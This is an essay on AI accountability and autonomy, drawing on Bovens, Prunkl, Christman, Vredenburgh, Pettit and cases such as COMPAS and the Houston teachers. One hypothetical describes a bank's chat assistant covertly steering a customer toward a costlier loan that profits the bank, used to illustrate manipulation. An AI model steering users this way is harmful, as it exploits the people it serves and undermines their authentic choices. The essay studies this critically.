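# Accountability for AI systems and individual autonomy

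## What accountability and autonomy mean, and how AI systems bear on both

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Autonomy is a person's actual ability to govern their own life by beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. AI systems affect both. Banks, hospitals, courts and public offices use them in decisions about people. Search engines, social media platforms and chat assistants use them to select what people see and answer their questions. Defenders of explanation, appeal and human oversight say these safeguards keep people in charge of their lives. Critics doubt that the safeguards help much when an AI system shapes what a person believes or wants without their noticing.

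Official documents use both "autonomy" and "accountability" loosely. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2022) reviewed AI guidelines and found that some never define autonomy, while others attach quite different demands to it. The European Commission's expert group on AI takes respect for autonomy to mean protection from unjustified coercion, deception or manipulation. Other documents call for people to keep the power to decide, or to understand and control autonomous machines. These demands are distinct, since a rule against manipulating voters online does not give the passenger of a driverless car authority over the car. Accountability is no better defined. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

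### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders in his realm to give a count of what they owned, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. Today citizens expect the authorities to account to them instead. To make the idea usable, Bovens reduces it to a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

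Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, debate and judgement are enough, but Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen (officials who investigate citizens' complaints) often have no power to punish but still secure redress. Consequences in his sense include fines, resignations, damaging publicity and vetoes that block or amend a decision.

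His definition excludes several things that are commonly treated as accountability. Transparency gives a forum information, but a bank that publishes its lending criteria has not yet answered to anyone in particular. Consultation gathers views before a policy is made, whereas an actor gives account afterward, although the prospect of a bad verdict often makes it more careful in advance. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, incentives and laws, which all direct conduct without anyone having to justify their actions.

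Suppose Ana applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her details through a scoring model, software that uses past borrowers' records to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Her score falls below the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses her. Ana is the decision subject, the person about whom an AI system, or someone using one, makes a decision.

In *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (2023), Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi name three conditions that must hold for anyone to be answerable for an AI system: authority recognition, interrogation and limitation of power. In Ana's case, the bank would have to recognise that someone has the standing to demand an account of the refusal. They would have to be able to question the bank about the score and get answers. The bank's power over applicants would also need limits, so that it could not carry on as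 before whatever the questioning revealed.

The actor is harder to identify. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI itself as the actor, and complains that in too many cases people cannot question or have a discussion with today's AI, let alone sanction it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) stays closer to Bovens. Its actors are the people and organisations that develop, manufacture, deploy or use a system, and its forums are courts, supervisors and auditors. The second reading is safer for a scoring model, because a bank has a reputation and money to lose and the model has neither.

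Even so, the bank is seldom the only party involved. One firm may build the model, another may supply the data, the bank's risk department sets the threshold and a loan officer signs the letter. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and describes four ways forums deal with it. They can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Holding the whole bank to account is the practical option for Ana, because she doesn't have to find out which employee did what. This works less well when two companies are involved. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers a public body that uses software into which the developer built its own goals. If citizens can demand an answer from the public body but not from the developer, they have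 answerability only in form. The same would be true for Ana if the bank could tell her only that the supplier's score was too low.

The choice of forum matters as much for autonomy. Bovens's definition does not require the forum to be the person affected. A regulator could question the bank, find fault and fine it without Ana hearing about it. She might be better off, but she would have had no say. Kun's stated aim, AI that is accountable to the people it affects, is narrower and more demanding.

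### Four mechanisms

Explanation, contestation, human oversight and audit each implement part of the accountability relationship. They differ in who starts them, when they happen and what they can change.

An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system or institution reached a particular decision. The bank may send one with the refusal, or Ana may have to ask for it. It usually comes after the decision has been made, and it does not overturn the refusal. But it can inform Ana's next step. She might correct an error in her file, pay off a debt or apply elsewhere. The main obstacle to explanation is opacity, which means that people cannot learn why a system produced its output because of secrecy or technical complexity.

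Contestation goes further, because it lets the people affected by a decision challenge it and have it changed. Ana has to start the process herself after the refusal, and she needs someone on the other side with the power to reverse that refusal. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for large language models (the systems behind chat assistants), describes such routes in several fields. Its examples include a hospital's clinical governance for patients, consumer-finance rules for bank customers, and administrative complaint procedures for citizens. In some places these routes are legal rights.

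Human oversight is review of an AI system by a person with the power to correct, override or stop it. The bank arranges this review, so Ana doesn't have to do anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish a reviewer who checks each output before it takes effect ("in the loop") from a supervisor who watches the system's behaviour in aggregate ("on the loop"). They add escalation, which fixes in advance who must deal with a doubtful case and how fast, and override authority, the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Oversight can therefore stop a bad refusal before Ana receives it. They also warn of ceremonial review, in which the human signs off without examining the evidence. A loan officer who reviews scores is part of the bank, so on Bovens's terms the officer's work is a form of control. It becomes part of accountability only if the officer or the bank must justify it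 to some forum.

In an audit, a third party examines a system's behaviour, usually across many users. A regulator, a researcher or the bank itself can commission one, before the system goes into use or at intervals afterwards. An auditor can detect patterns that no single applicant could see, for instance that the model refuses people from one district far more often than people elsewhere with similar finances. The remedy tends to reach future applicants, and Ana's own refusal may stand. Auditors also cannot always impose a remedy. Bovens notes that many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but must leave enforcement to parliament.

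Accountability includes powers of correction, which research on AI tends to overlook. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) compares definitions of accountability from health care, politics and other fields and finds that they broadly share a power to impose sanctions, demand changes and provide redress. Yet when Chaturvedi and colleagues coded 122 studies by the aspects of accountability they covered, disclosure and oversight were the most common, and enforcement and redress were the least common.

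### Autonomy as authenticity and agency

Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values, motives and reasons are their own and not the product of manipulative or distorting influence. Agency means that the person can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options.

Her examples of harm to authenticity include manipulation that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, and recommendation systems that shape people's beliefs by amplifying conspiracy theories. A subtler example is adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is on offer. A system that preselects the options may encourage this, especially since people tend to favour a computer's suggestions. Her examples of harm to agency include lost opportunities, as when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care.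 She also lists restrictions of liberty through surveillance, paternalism, and the gradual loss of decision-making skill in people who hand too many decisions to machines.

Not every philosopher would count all of this as autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), which John Christman revised in 2025, generally separates autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some accounts, with enough resources to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires are one's own, and whether one is competent to reason and exercise self-control. On that narrower usage, a bank that refuses Ana a loan limits her freedom but not her autonomy. Prunkl's wider usage suits the debate about automated decisions better, because those who say that such decisions threaten autonomy mostly mean that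 people lose options. But some of the disagreement over whether accountability protects autonomy is about how much the word "autonomy" covers.

Every desire has outside causes, so authenticity needs a test. Prunkl uses Christman's, under which a decision or desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) sets out the full version from Christman's book *The Politics of Persons*. The person must be competent to form intentions and capable of critical reflection. One then imagines them reflecting at length, free of distorting factors, in varied circumstances and with an adequate description of how the desire or value came about. The desire or value passes unless the person would feel or judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of their own life.

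The test is hypothetical, so a person can pass without ever having reflected. It also takes history into account, so how a preference arose matters, and being content when choosing does not settle whether a person passes. Prunkl concludes that researchers cannot tell whether an AI system manipulates its users merely by watching what they do. They have to give users the chance to reflect and then ask them whether they endorse their decisions.

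Critics find the test too weak, on different grounds. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Politics of Persons* objects that someone who had never asked what a good life is could still count as fully autonomous, and that the test allows other people to judge on a person's behalf what he or she would accept. Quante finds "alienated" ambiguous. If autonomy is defeated only by alienation deep enough to leave someone without a minimally settled sense of self, hardly anything fails the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an older objection to such tests, that manipulation or oppression may have tainted the reflection as well as the desire. Christman's ban on distorting factors is meant to answer this objection, but someone still has to decide which factors distort. Christman framed his conditions for a person's basic values and commitments, while Prunkl applies the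 test to single decisions. Only her lighter version, with a milder sense of alienation, is of much use for ordinary consumer choices.

### Deciding about people and influencing what they decide

The refusal of Ana's loan is an example of the first of two broad uses of AI, in which a system, or an institution relying on it, decides something about a person. Ana still knows what she wants and why, but the bank's decision has closed an option to her. If the refusal is mistaken or unfair, the harm is to her agency.

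In another version of the story, Ana qualifies for two loans from the same bank and asks the chat assistant on its website which would suit her. The bank earns more on the more expensive one. The assistant describes that loan first and at length, answers her worry about monthly payments by pointing to its longer term, and mentions the cheaper loan only in passing. Ana takes the more expensive loan and believes that she weighed the matter up for herself. Both loans were open to her throughout, and the decision was hers, but her reasons for it may not have been her own, which is a question of authenticity.

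Under Christman's test, the answer depends on how Ana reacts if she later learns how the assistant presented the two loans, and why. The choice passes if she says that low monthly payments were what she needed, but not if she feels that someone used her and wants to disown it. The same steering could therefore leave one customer's authenticity intact and damage another's. In either case, somebody first has to tell Ana what happened, because covert influence is by definition influence that a person is unaware of and could not easily discover. Some philosophers go further and treat being hidden as what makes influence manipulative.

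The two uses partly overlap. A more expensive loan leaves Ana with less money and so fewer options later, which also affects her agency. A recommendation system that hides some offers and promotes others affects both sides at once. The distinction is still useful because the bank's role changes with it. After a refusal, Ana has every reason to ask about the decision, which has a date, a result and an institution responsible for it, whereas after the chat there is only her own choice. If she did ask the assistant why it had favoured one loan, it would produce a fluent reply. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe this pattern in generative systems generally, where users interact with a machine that seems responsive while the humans responsible become less visible.

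Accountability might be necessary for autonomy, sufficient for it, both or neither. To test whether it is necessary, imagine a bank whose model scored Ana correctly every time and which never had to justify a refusal to anyone. Either she could govern her own life under that arrangement, or she would lack something that only a right to an answer can supply. To test whether accountability is sufficient, imagine instead that the bank explained every refusal, heard every appeal, reviewed every score and opened its systems to auditors, but Ana still left the chat with a loan she would disown if she knew how she had come to choose it.

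## The view that respect for autonomy requires explanation

Several philosophers who tie explanation to autonomy hold that a bank would fail to respect Ana, an applicant, if it never gave reasons, even if it scored every applicant correctly. Some start from what treatment a person could accept, others from what people need to know to plan their lives, and others from what protection people need inside powerful institutions. These premises determine what the bank would have to tell Ana and whether it would owe as much explanation to someone who was refused something trivial.

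### Treatment that everyone affected could endorse

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, take autonomy to include the capacity to work out what matters to oneself and to act on it. To explain why people should respect this capacity in others, they borrow a Kantian argument from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Someone who treats their own choices as worth pursuing is treating their capacity to set values as a source of value. That capacity cannot be valuable just because it is theirs, so it must be valuable in other people too. John Stuart Mill offers another argument for readers who reject Kantian ethics. People usually know best how to advance what they care about, and doing so is part of living well, so anyone who wants to promote well-being has reason to respect autonomy.

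Immanuel Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means is vague about what respect requires, and Rubel and colleagues sharpen it with two principles from Derek Parfit. The first forbids treating people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. The second, a version of the Golden Rule, requires us to treat everyone as we would be willing to be treated if we stood in all their positions and were relevantly like them. The second principle brings in other people's interests, which consent alone might leave out. John Rawls adds that people are reasonable as well as rational, meaning that they will accept fair terms of cooperation if others do. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism bases morality on what people can justify to one another, and holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

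Rubel and colleagues derive their Reasonable Endorsement Test from these sources. The test permits an action only if it falls under principles that every person subject to it could reasonably endorse. A person can endorse a principle because it fits her own values or because it sets fair terms of cooperation. Ana may therefore hate being refused a loan and still have no complaint under the test, if the refusal follows from lending rules that she would accept as fair to both borrowers and savers.

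Whether people could endorse a decision system depends mainly on four criteria. Reliability is consistent accuracy. Responsibility means the system judges people on things they are, and should be, answerable for. Stakes are what people stand to lose. Relative burden is whether the system burdens some people more than others for arbitrary or unjustifiable reasons, or adds to a disadvantage they already have.

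These criteria are illustrated with IMPACT, a scoring system that Washington, DC's public schools used to find and remove ineffective teachers. The schools dismissed teachers with scores in roughly the lowest 2 per cent in 2010 and the lowest 5 per cent in 2011. A large part of the score came from a value-added model, which uses pupils' annual test results to estimate each teacher's contribution to their progress. The American Statistical Association warns that, in studies of such models, teachers account for only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores, and that the resulting rankings are unstable. Poverty also affects test results, and in the city's poorest ward 88 per cent of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the wealthiest.

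Dismissing a bad teacher harms the teacher but may be justified, so losing a job does not by itself show that a teacher was wronged. Rubel and colleagues argue that IMPACT wronged teachers because they could not reasonably endorse it. Their careers depended on scores that were unreliable and reflected conditions outside their control, as would happen if pupils did badly because a classroom had no air conditioning. Teachers might have accepted the same flawed model if the schools had only given them the scores privately as feedback. Rubel and colleagues also find it plausible that IMPACT fell harder on teachers from minority groups, who tend to work in the poorer wards. They rely on a published commentary for this claim, and the statistical warning concerns value-added models in general, so the case against IMPACT is reasonable but partly indirect.

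*Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) uses the sentencing of Eric Loomis to distinguish a wrong from a harm. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge consulted a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will offend again, and gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The tool's developer, Northpointe, warns against using it for sentencing. But it is hard to show that COMPAS harmed Loomis, because he may well have received the same sentence without it, and because he is white and the tool appears to disadvantage Black defendants.

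By their criteria, the court still wronged Loomis. Researchers associated with Northpointe estimate that COMPAS is about 68 per cent accurate. Its questionnaire includes questions about how old the defendant was when his parents separated and whether a parent or sibling had been in jail. Prison is the harshest punishment that Wisconsin imposes. The same scores would be easier to endorse if they were used for their intended purposes, such as matching offenders with drug treatment, housing and supervision.

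Relative burden is more complicated. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rates. Rubel and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that both findings can be true. A tool rates 200 of 300 Black defendants and 50 of 150 white defendants high-risk, and 80 per cent of the high-risk people in each group reoffend. A high score is then equally reliable for both groups, but it is wrong for 40 of the 300 Black defendants (about 13 per cent) and 10 of the 150 white defendants (just under 7 per cent). If the difference arises because police stop and search Black people more often, the tool adds to a burden they already bear. Loomis could not make this complaint on his own behalf, but it still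 counts against COMPAS because the test requires principles that each person subject to the system could endorse.

None of the four criteria concerns what a decision-maker tells people. A bank that judged Ana accurately, on her own finances, and placed no unfair burden on any group could meet all four without telling her anything. The test therefore rules out bad systems but does not establish a duty to explain good ones. Rubel and colleagues leave room for such a duty, since they call the criteria necessary but not sufficient for permissible use.

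Hill, in *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, doubts that even the verdicts on bad systems depend on autonomy. He imagines an AI that looks after the survivors of a nuclear war but will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. Surely one survivor may hug another, but the survivors could not all reasonably endorse a principle permitting the hug, because their agreement would get them killed. Hill grants that the test of reasonable endorsement may work well enough in schools and courts, which are far removed from this example. His more damaging objection is that the four criteria are enough to reach the verdicts on teacher scoring and COMPAS, and that a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can use the same criteria. Hill is probably right about systems that are inaccurate or biased. If the score left Loomis's sentence unchanged, however, a consequentialist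 would have to explain the wrong by what the practice does to other defendants.

### A claim to know where one stands

Rubel and colleagues defend the duty to explain on separate grounds. People need information to build the important parts of their lives around their values, so withholding it without good reason fails to respect them. Rubel and colleagues distinguish practical agency, the ability to take actions that realise one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand the important facts of one's life, whether or not one can do anything about them. On cognitive agency, they draw on the philosopher Thomas Hill Jr., who argued that a lie is an affront even when it doesn't change what the victim does, because it prevents her from interpreting her own situation. They hold that withholding information can do the same.

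Houston's schools used a value-added model whose developer kept the method secret even from the school district. If teachers had known how it worked, they could have exercised practical agency by adapting their lessons, challenging the model in court or bargaining over its use. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of every school, which might have changed every other teacher's score. A dismissed teacher who learns this may never get her job back, but she can exercise cognitive agency, because she understands her situation better and has less reason to believe that the score proved her incompetent.

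Extending the argument from lying to withholding information requires a limit, because nobody owes other people every fact that might help them. The claim to information is therefore conditional and defeasible (weightier considerations can override it). A person has a claim based on practical agency only if the system has restricted what she can do in a matter that bears heavily on her life and the information would help her correct or soften the effect. Her claim is stronger if the system purports to judge things she is responsible for, and also if it contains errors. High stakes are enough for a claim based on cognitive agency, but this claim requires less detail. She needs to know that an automated system played a part, what its main limitations are and which factors counted.

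Loomis had to decide whether to appeal, but as Rubel and colleagues point out, he could not tell whether the information that went into COMPAS was accurate or whether anyone had applied the tool properly to his case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought he knew enough, because a published guide described the inputs, most of which were either fixed facts, such as his criminal record, or answers he had given himself. But a list of inputs does not show how much each one counted, so part of his practical claim remains unmet. His cognitive claim was easier to satisfy, because the trial judge had stated independent reasons for the sentence. A loan officer could also give Ana reasons without disclosing how the model works, if the officer had reasons beyond the score.

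### Knowing how to affect a decision

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, considers an accurate system, an imagined program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It chooses at least as well as any team of people, any other program or any combination of the two. Applicants can demand that a separate, non-AI system consider them, the government answers for any mistakes, and people trust the program. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange programme, or how much time she can keep for friends, family or learning the sitar.

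Vaassen starts from the premise that autonomy includes shaping one's life through deliberate action. To do this, people need to know how their conduct affects the decisions on which their goals depend, and causal explanations supply this knowledge. On the account he adopts, one thing causally explains another if changing it, while leaving other causes alone, goes with a change in the outcome or its probability. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she cannot grasp such explanations. He concludes that an opaque system that makes life-changing decisions undermines the autonomy of those it affects, even if it is accurate and fair. People do not need to understand the system's internal workings, just as they can use a volume control without understanding its circuit.

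Critics such as Cordasco and Véliz rank accurate decisions above explanations, but in GOV-1 nobody could improve the accuracy, and the student still lacks something she needs. It is less clear that this is autonomy, because a student who reasons carefully from a wrong guess about GOV-1 is still acting on her own beliefs and values. Vaassen replies that even Christman requires some reliable connection between beliefs and reality. But Christman's example is a person whose desires rest on false information from a manipulator and who would reject that way of forming beliefs, whereas nobody has manipulated the student. In Prunkl's terms, she has lost agency but not authenticity, so Vaassen's conclusion depends on the wider usage of "autonomy".

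GOV-1 also shows that explanation can be missing when much of accountability is in place. Applicants already have a remedy and a government that answers for mistakes, but they lack guidance, which the government could publish before anyone applied. Vaassen's argument supports publishing the criteria more directly than it supports sending a letter of reasons after each refusal.

Vaassen concedes that openness has drawbacks. If attending an expensive private university improves an applicant's chances, publishing the fact helps those who can pay. If students know that membership of a debate club counts, they will join for the credit, and membership will become a poorer sign of skill. Experts who must give only reasons that laypeople can follow may stop relying on other good reasons. In Vaassen's argument, explanation matters only as a means to autonomy, so drawbacks like these can sometimes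 outweigh its value.

### Protection inside powerful institutions

Vredenburgh (2022) argues for a right to explanation, which puts decision-makers under a firmer obligation. Following Scanlon, she understands rights as constraints on the discretion of people and institutions. A proposed constraint is a right if it meets three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And it must impose a tolerable burden, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.

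She has in mind an interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's conduct to their rules. People want a say in the rules, and once rules exist, they need to plan around them and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, where a few officials hold power over everyone else's prospects and knowledge of the rules is scattered across the organisation. Her model of such an institution is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, where Josef K. never learns the charge against him, so he cannot contest it and could not have adjusted his behaviour to avoid it. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, raised a similar complaint about IMPACT when she asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

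Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of wrongdoing, which an audit can produce, does not protect people as well as explanations do. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal employment commission. Most applicants would not have understood the significance of the score. They need to hear why the employer thinks a test result or a credit score is relevant before they can see what is wrong with using it. The case shows that raw evidence is often not enough, but Vredenburgh acknowledges that it does not show that employers owe reasons for most rejections.

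Vredenburgh faces a dilemma, because a simple explanation may leave out what people need, while a detailed one is useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would help, but decision-makers would have to collect far more data and document every decision in detail. She proposes that they owe people only a high-level account of the rules, which can stay simple even when the model is complex, and that people should have free experts and advocates to help them use it, as welfare claimants often have caseworkers. When Indiana automated welfare eligibility in a pilot programme, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which paper or signature was missing.

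Her most persuasive example of a general rule at work comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to find people who had received too much welfare. The algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so the government sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who earned a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the errors without a detailed account of their own case.

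Vredenburgh's evidence on cost is less complete. Laws in several fields already require officials, employers or lenders to give reasons, which suggests that they can afford to do so. But this is little evidence of what it would cost to provide experts free of charge, which she does not estimate. A simple account of a complex model must also be accurate, and explanation software does not guarantee that.

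### What the bank would have to tell Ana

Suppose the bank refused Ana because her debt payments were too high for her income. It could tell her the general rule, which is to turn down applicants whose payments exceed a third of their income because many of them fall behind. It could tell her how the rule applied to her, by saying that her file shows payments of 40 per cent of her income, including a car loan. Or it could tell her what would have changed the result, such as paying off the car loan.

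Vredenburgh gives priority to the general rule. In her view, Ana should learn the rule, the bank's reasons for it, and what generally helps borrowers to repay, but she does not usually need to know the motives behind her own refusal. This is enough if Ana can compare the rule with her circumstances, as the Australian claimants could. But if she repaid the car loan years ago and doesn't know that the bank still lists it, she needs the individual facts to find the mistake, as Loomis did to check his score.

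Vaassen gives priority to the changes Ana could make, but only the useful ones. A record of the model's internal calculations would be accurate but would not help her. Neither would a pattern that very slightly raises the chance of approval for a few unusual applicants. She needs patterns that hold across many cases. She also needs several realistic options, because the smallest change by the bank's measure may not be the easiest for her. For example, she might find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another district.

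In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that telling people only what would reverse a decision gives the institution power over how they live, because they can get what they want by complying but cannot judge whether the demand makes sense. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to try. Pamuk would prefer governments to justify the whole system to the public.

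Pamuk is writing about the state, which has more power over people than a bank has over a customer who can go elsewhere. Still, if Ana pays off the car loan on the bank's advice, she has adapted to its rule without learning whether the rule is any good. Vaassen's several options reduce her dependence on the bank but do not remove it. She can challenge the rule itself only if she knows the reasons for it. The bank's letter should therefore give the rule and its purpose, the facts about Ana the bank relied on, and more than one way to qualify.

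### Which decisions need an explanation

None of these arguments implies that institutions must explain every decision. Vaassen limits his argument to life-changing decisions. For Vredenburgh, the duty applies only when the stakes are high and people cannot avoid the institution, and it varies with what the institution does. Where an institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. Where it distributes benefits, she accepts more abstract explanations. The Reasonable Endorsement Test formally covers every action, but people can more easily endorse a flawed system when little depends on it.

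Ana's refusal may or may not be serious enough to require an explanation. On Vredenburgh's view, credit matters more in a society where poorer people need loans to pay for education. A personalised explanation matters less where banks use many different scoring models, since another lender may accept someone whom the first one refused. Refusal of a loan to start a business in a town with one bank would easily qualify, while refusal of a shop's credit card probably would not. A weakness of judging the stakes one decision at a time is that a hundred small refusals, each too minor to require an explanation, could together restrict someone's life as much as one large refusal.

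The same limits exclude much everyday influence. A claim based on practical agency arises only when a system has restricted what someone can do, and the view's defenders do not count political advertisements, music recommendations or suggested routes as restrictions. The assistant that steered Ana toward the more expensive loan did not refuse her anything, so her claim to learn how it had steered her would have to rest on cognitive agency, and on whether the extra cost mattered enough to her life.

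## The view that autonomy requires a right to contest and human oversight

A letter from Ana's bank might fully explain its refusal by showing that it counted a car loan she repaid years ago. If nobody at the bank has to look at her proof of repayment, she understands the refusal but cannot change it. She can't adapt her conduct either, as Vaassen's student could with an explanation, because her conduct wasn't at fault. Defenders of a right to contest conclude that people need some power over mistaken decisions, as well as knowledge of them, to govern their own lives. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation without contestability passive information, and a challenge without an explanation arbitrary.

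### The Houston teachers

Houston's teachers faced the same problem with the secret value-added model that their school district used to rate them. Their union and several teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, decided which of their claims could go to trial. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. It also admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available. Smith pointed out that a score might be wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal had a right to reasons detailed enough to let her show an error, and a general description of the method was not detailed enough.

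Smith let this procedural claim go forward. He rejected a separate claim that the model was too imprecise to judge teachers rationally, because the US Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools. The teachers therefore had a stronger case against being unable to check the measure than against its poor quality. Smith did not think the developer had to reveal its code. He reasoned that a public body should drop a policy if it cannot give people a fair process while relying on a secret algorithm.

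The case settled later that year, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as nobody could verify them. A single pre-trial ruling is a limited precedent, and this one depended on the teachers' constitutionally protected interest in their jobs. The case is still a clear example of people who knew what had counted against them, and roughly how, but could not act on it.

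### Due process for automated decisions

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only governments, so it would not help Ana against a private bank. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, and see merit in extending it to private decision-makers. Lawyers usually defend due process in two ways. A hearing catches errors, because the person affected often knows facts that the decision-maker does not. It also treats her as someone whose view of her own case matters, even if the result stays the same. Better models weaken the first defence but not the second, which is the one that connects due process to autonomy.

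American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on impact assessments and audits. Kaminski and Urban also want individuals to have a right to contest AI decisions. An auditor looking for patterns across applicants is unlikely to discover that a particular applicant repaid her car loan.

A right to contest has drawbacks. Hearings use up some of the savings that led institutions to automate, and a reviewer who trusts machines too much may be biased against anyone who challenges one. How lawmakers design the right therefore matters a great deal. Kaminski and Urban compare designs along two axes: from fixed rules to open standards, and from rights that mainly guarantee a procedure to rights that also settle what the person can win.

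Four existing schemes show how a right to contest can vary. US copyright law sets a procedural rule. People whose material a website has removed after a complaint can send a counter-notice, and the site must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a procedural standard, which requires institutions to let people contest certain automated decisions but does not set out the steps. The US Fair Credit Billing Act adds a substantive rule by listing the billing errors that a card company must correct. The European "right to be forgotten" adds a substantive standard, which entitles people to have search engines remove results about them that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public interest outweighs their claim.

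A purely procedural right would give Ana a hearing under the bank's own lending rule. That is enough if the bank is wrong about her debts, but not if she thinks the rule itself is unfair, because the bank could listen to her and then apply the same rule again. Fixed deadlines suit a lender with thousands of applicants because they leave less room for delay. An open standard covers cases that legislators did not foresee, but the bank decides what counts as a proper hearing until a court intervenes.

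### Freedom from unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for contestation that does not depend on errors. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take the other's interests and opinions into account. A slave with a kindly master may do as he pleases for years, but only as long as the master allows it. Pettit thinks it is plainly wrong to call the slave free during those years, as people who equate freedom with the absence of interference would have to do.

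States interfere with everyone through laws and taxes, and no citizen could consent to each decision. Pettit argues that such power is not arbitrary if people can effectively contest it. For this, officials must decide on grounds that people can dispute, and people need a channel for objecting and a forum that will hear and respond to their objections.

On this view, a bank that always scored Ana correctly but never had to answer for a refusal would still hold the wrong kind of power over her. It could raise its threshold or replace its model tomorrow, and she would have no say. Pettit's argument therefore supports a right to contest even where the due-process argument, which depends on errors, does not apply.

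Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. They would say that a master who is very unlikely to interfere takes away little freedom, as does a bank that is very unlikely to misjudge anyone. A bank that declines to lend to Ana also may not be interfering with her at all. Unlike the slave, she can try another lender, though this matters less if every lender buys its scores from the same agency and so judges her the same way. The republican argument is therefore strongest for institutions with power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, which also concern Vredenburgh.

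Pettit writes about freedom, and his argument bears on autonomy mainly through what Prunkl calls agency. A right to contest does not show whether Ana's desires are her own.

### Contestability by design

An appeals office could not have corrected a single Houston score without reanalyzing every school. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that designers should treat the possibility of challenge as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. He is responding to two weaknesses in the legal right to human intervention. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions made without human involvement or also those that a machine effectively shaped. Second, even where the right clearly applies, people may lack the information to use it, or the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. For Ana's bank, contestability by design might mean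 recording the data behind each score and being able to recalculate one applicant's score without changing the others.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, asks what a challenge has to consist of. Article 22 of the GDPR lists a right to human intervention, a right to express one's point of view and a right to contest the decision. The right to contest would add nothing to the other two if it only meant that an employee checks the output again. Sarra also finds a paradox. Once a person with real authority has reviewed the decision, it is no longer fully automated, so Ana might lose the right to contest it. If she contests it straight away, the bank might send her objection to another automated procedure, and she would then have to contest that result too.

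His solution is to read the rights as a progression, in which a person who has used one can still use the next. Contestation is at the top. He traces it to *litis contestatio*, the moment in a Roman lawsuit when the parties fixed the terms of their dispute for a judge. A contest in this sense requires an exchange of arguments. The bank would have to hear Ana, consider her evidence and have a neutral person decide. It would also have to give her reasons, since she cannot argue against a decision whose grounds she doesn't know. If an employee silently confirms that the software worked correctly, that counts as human intervention but not as a contest.

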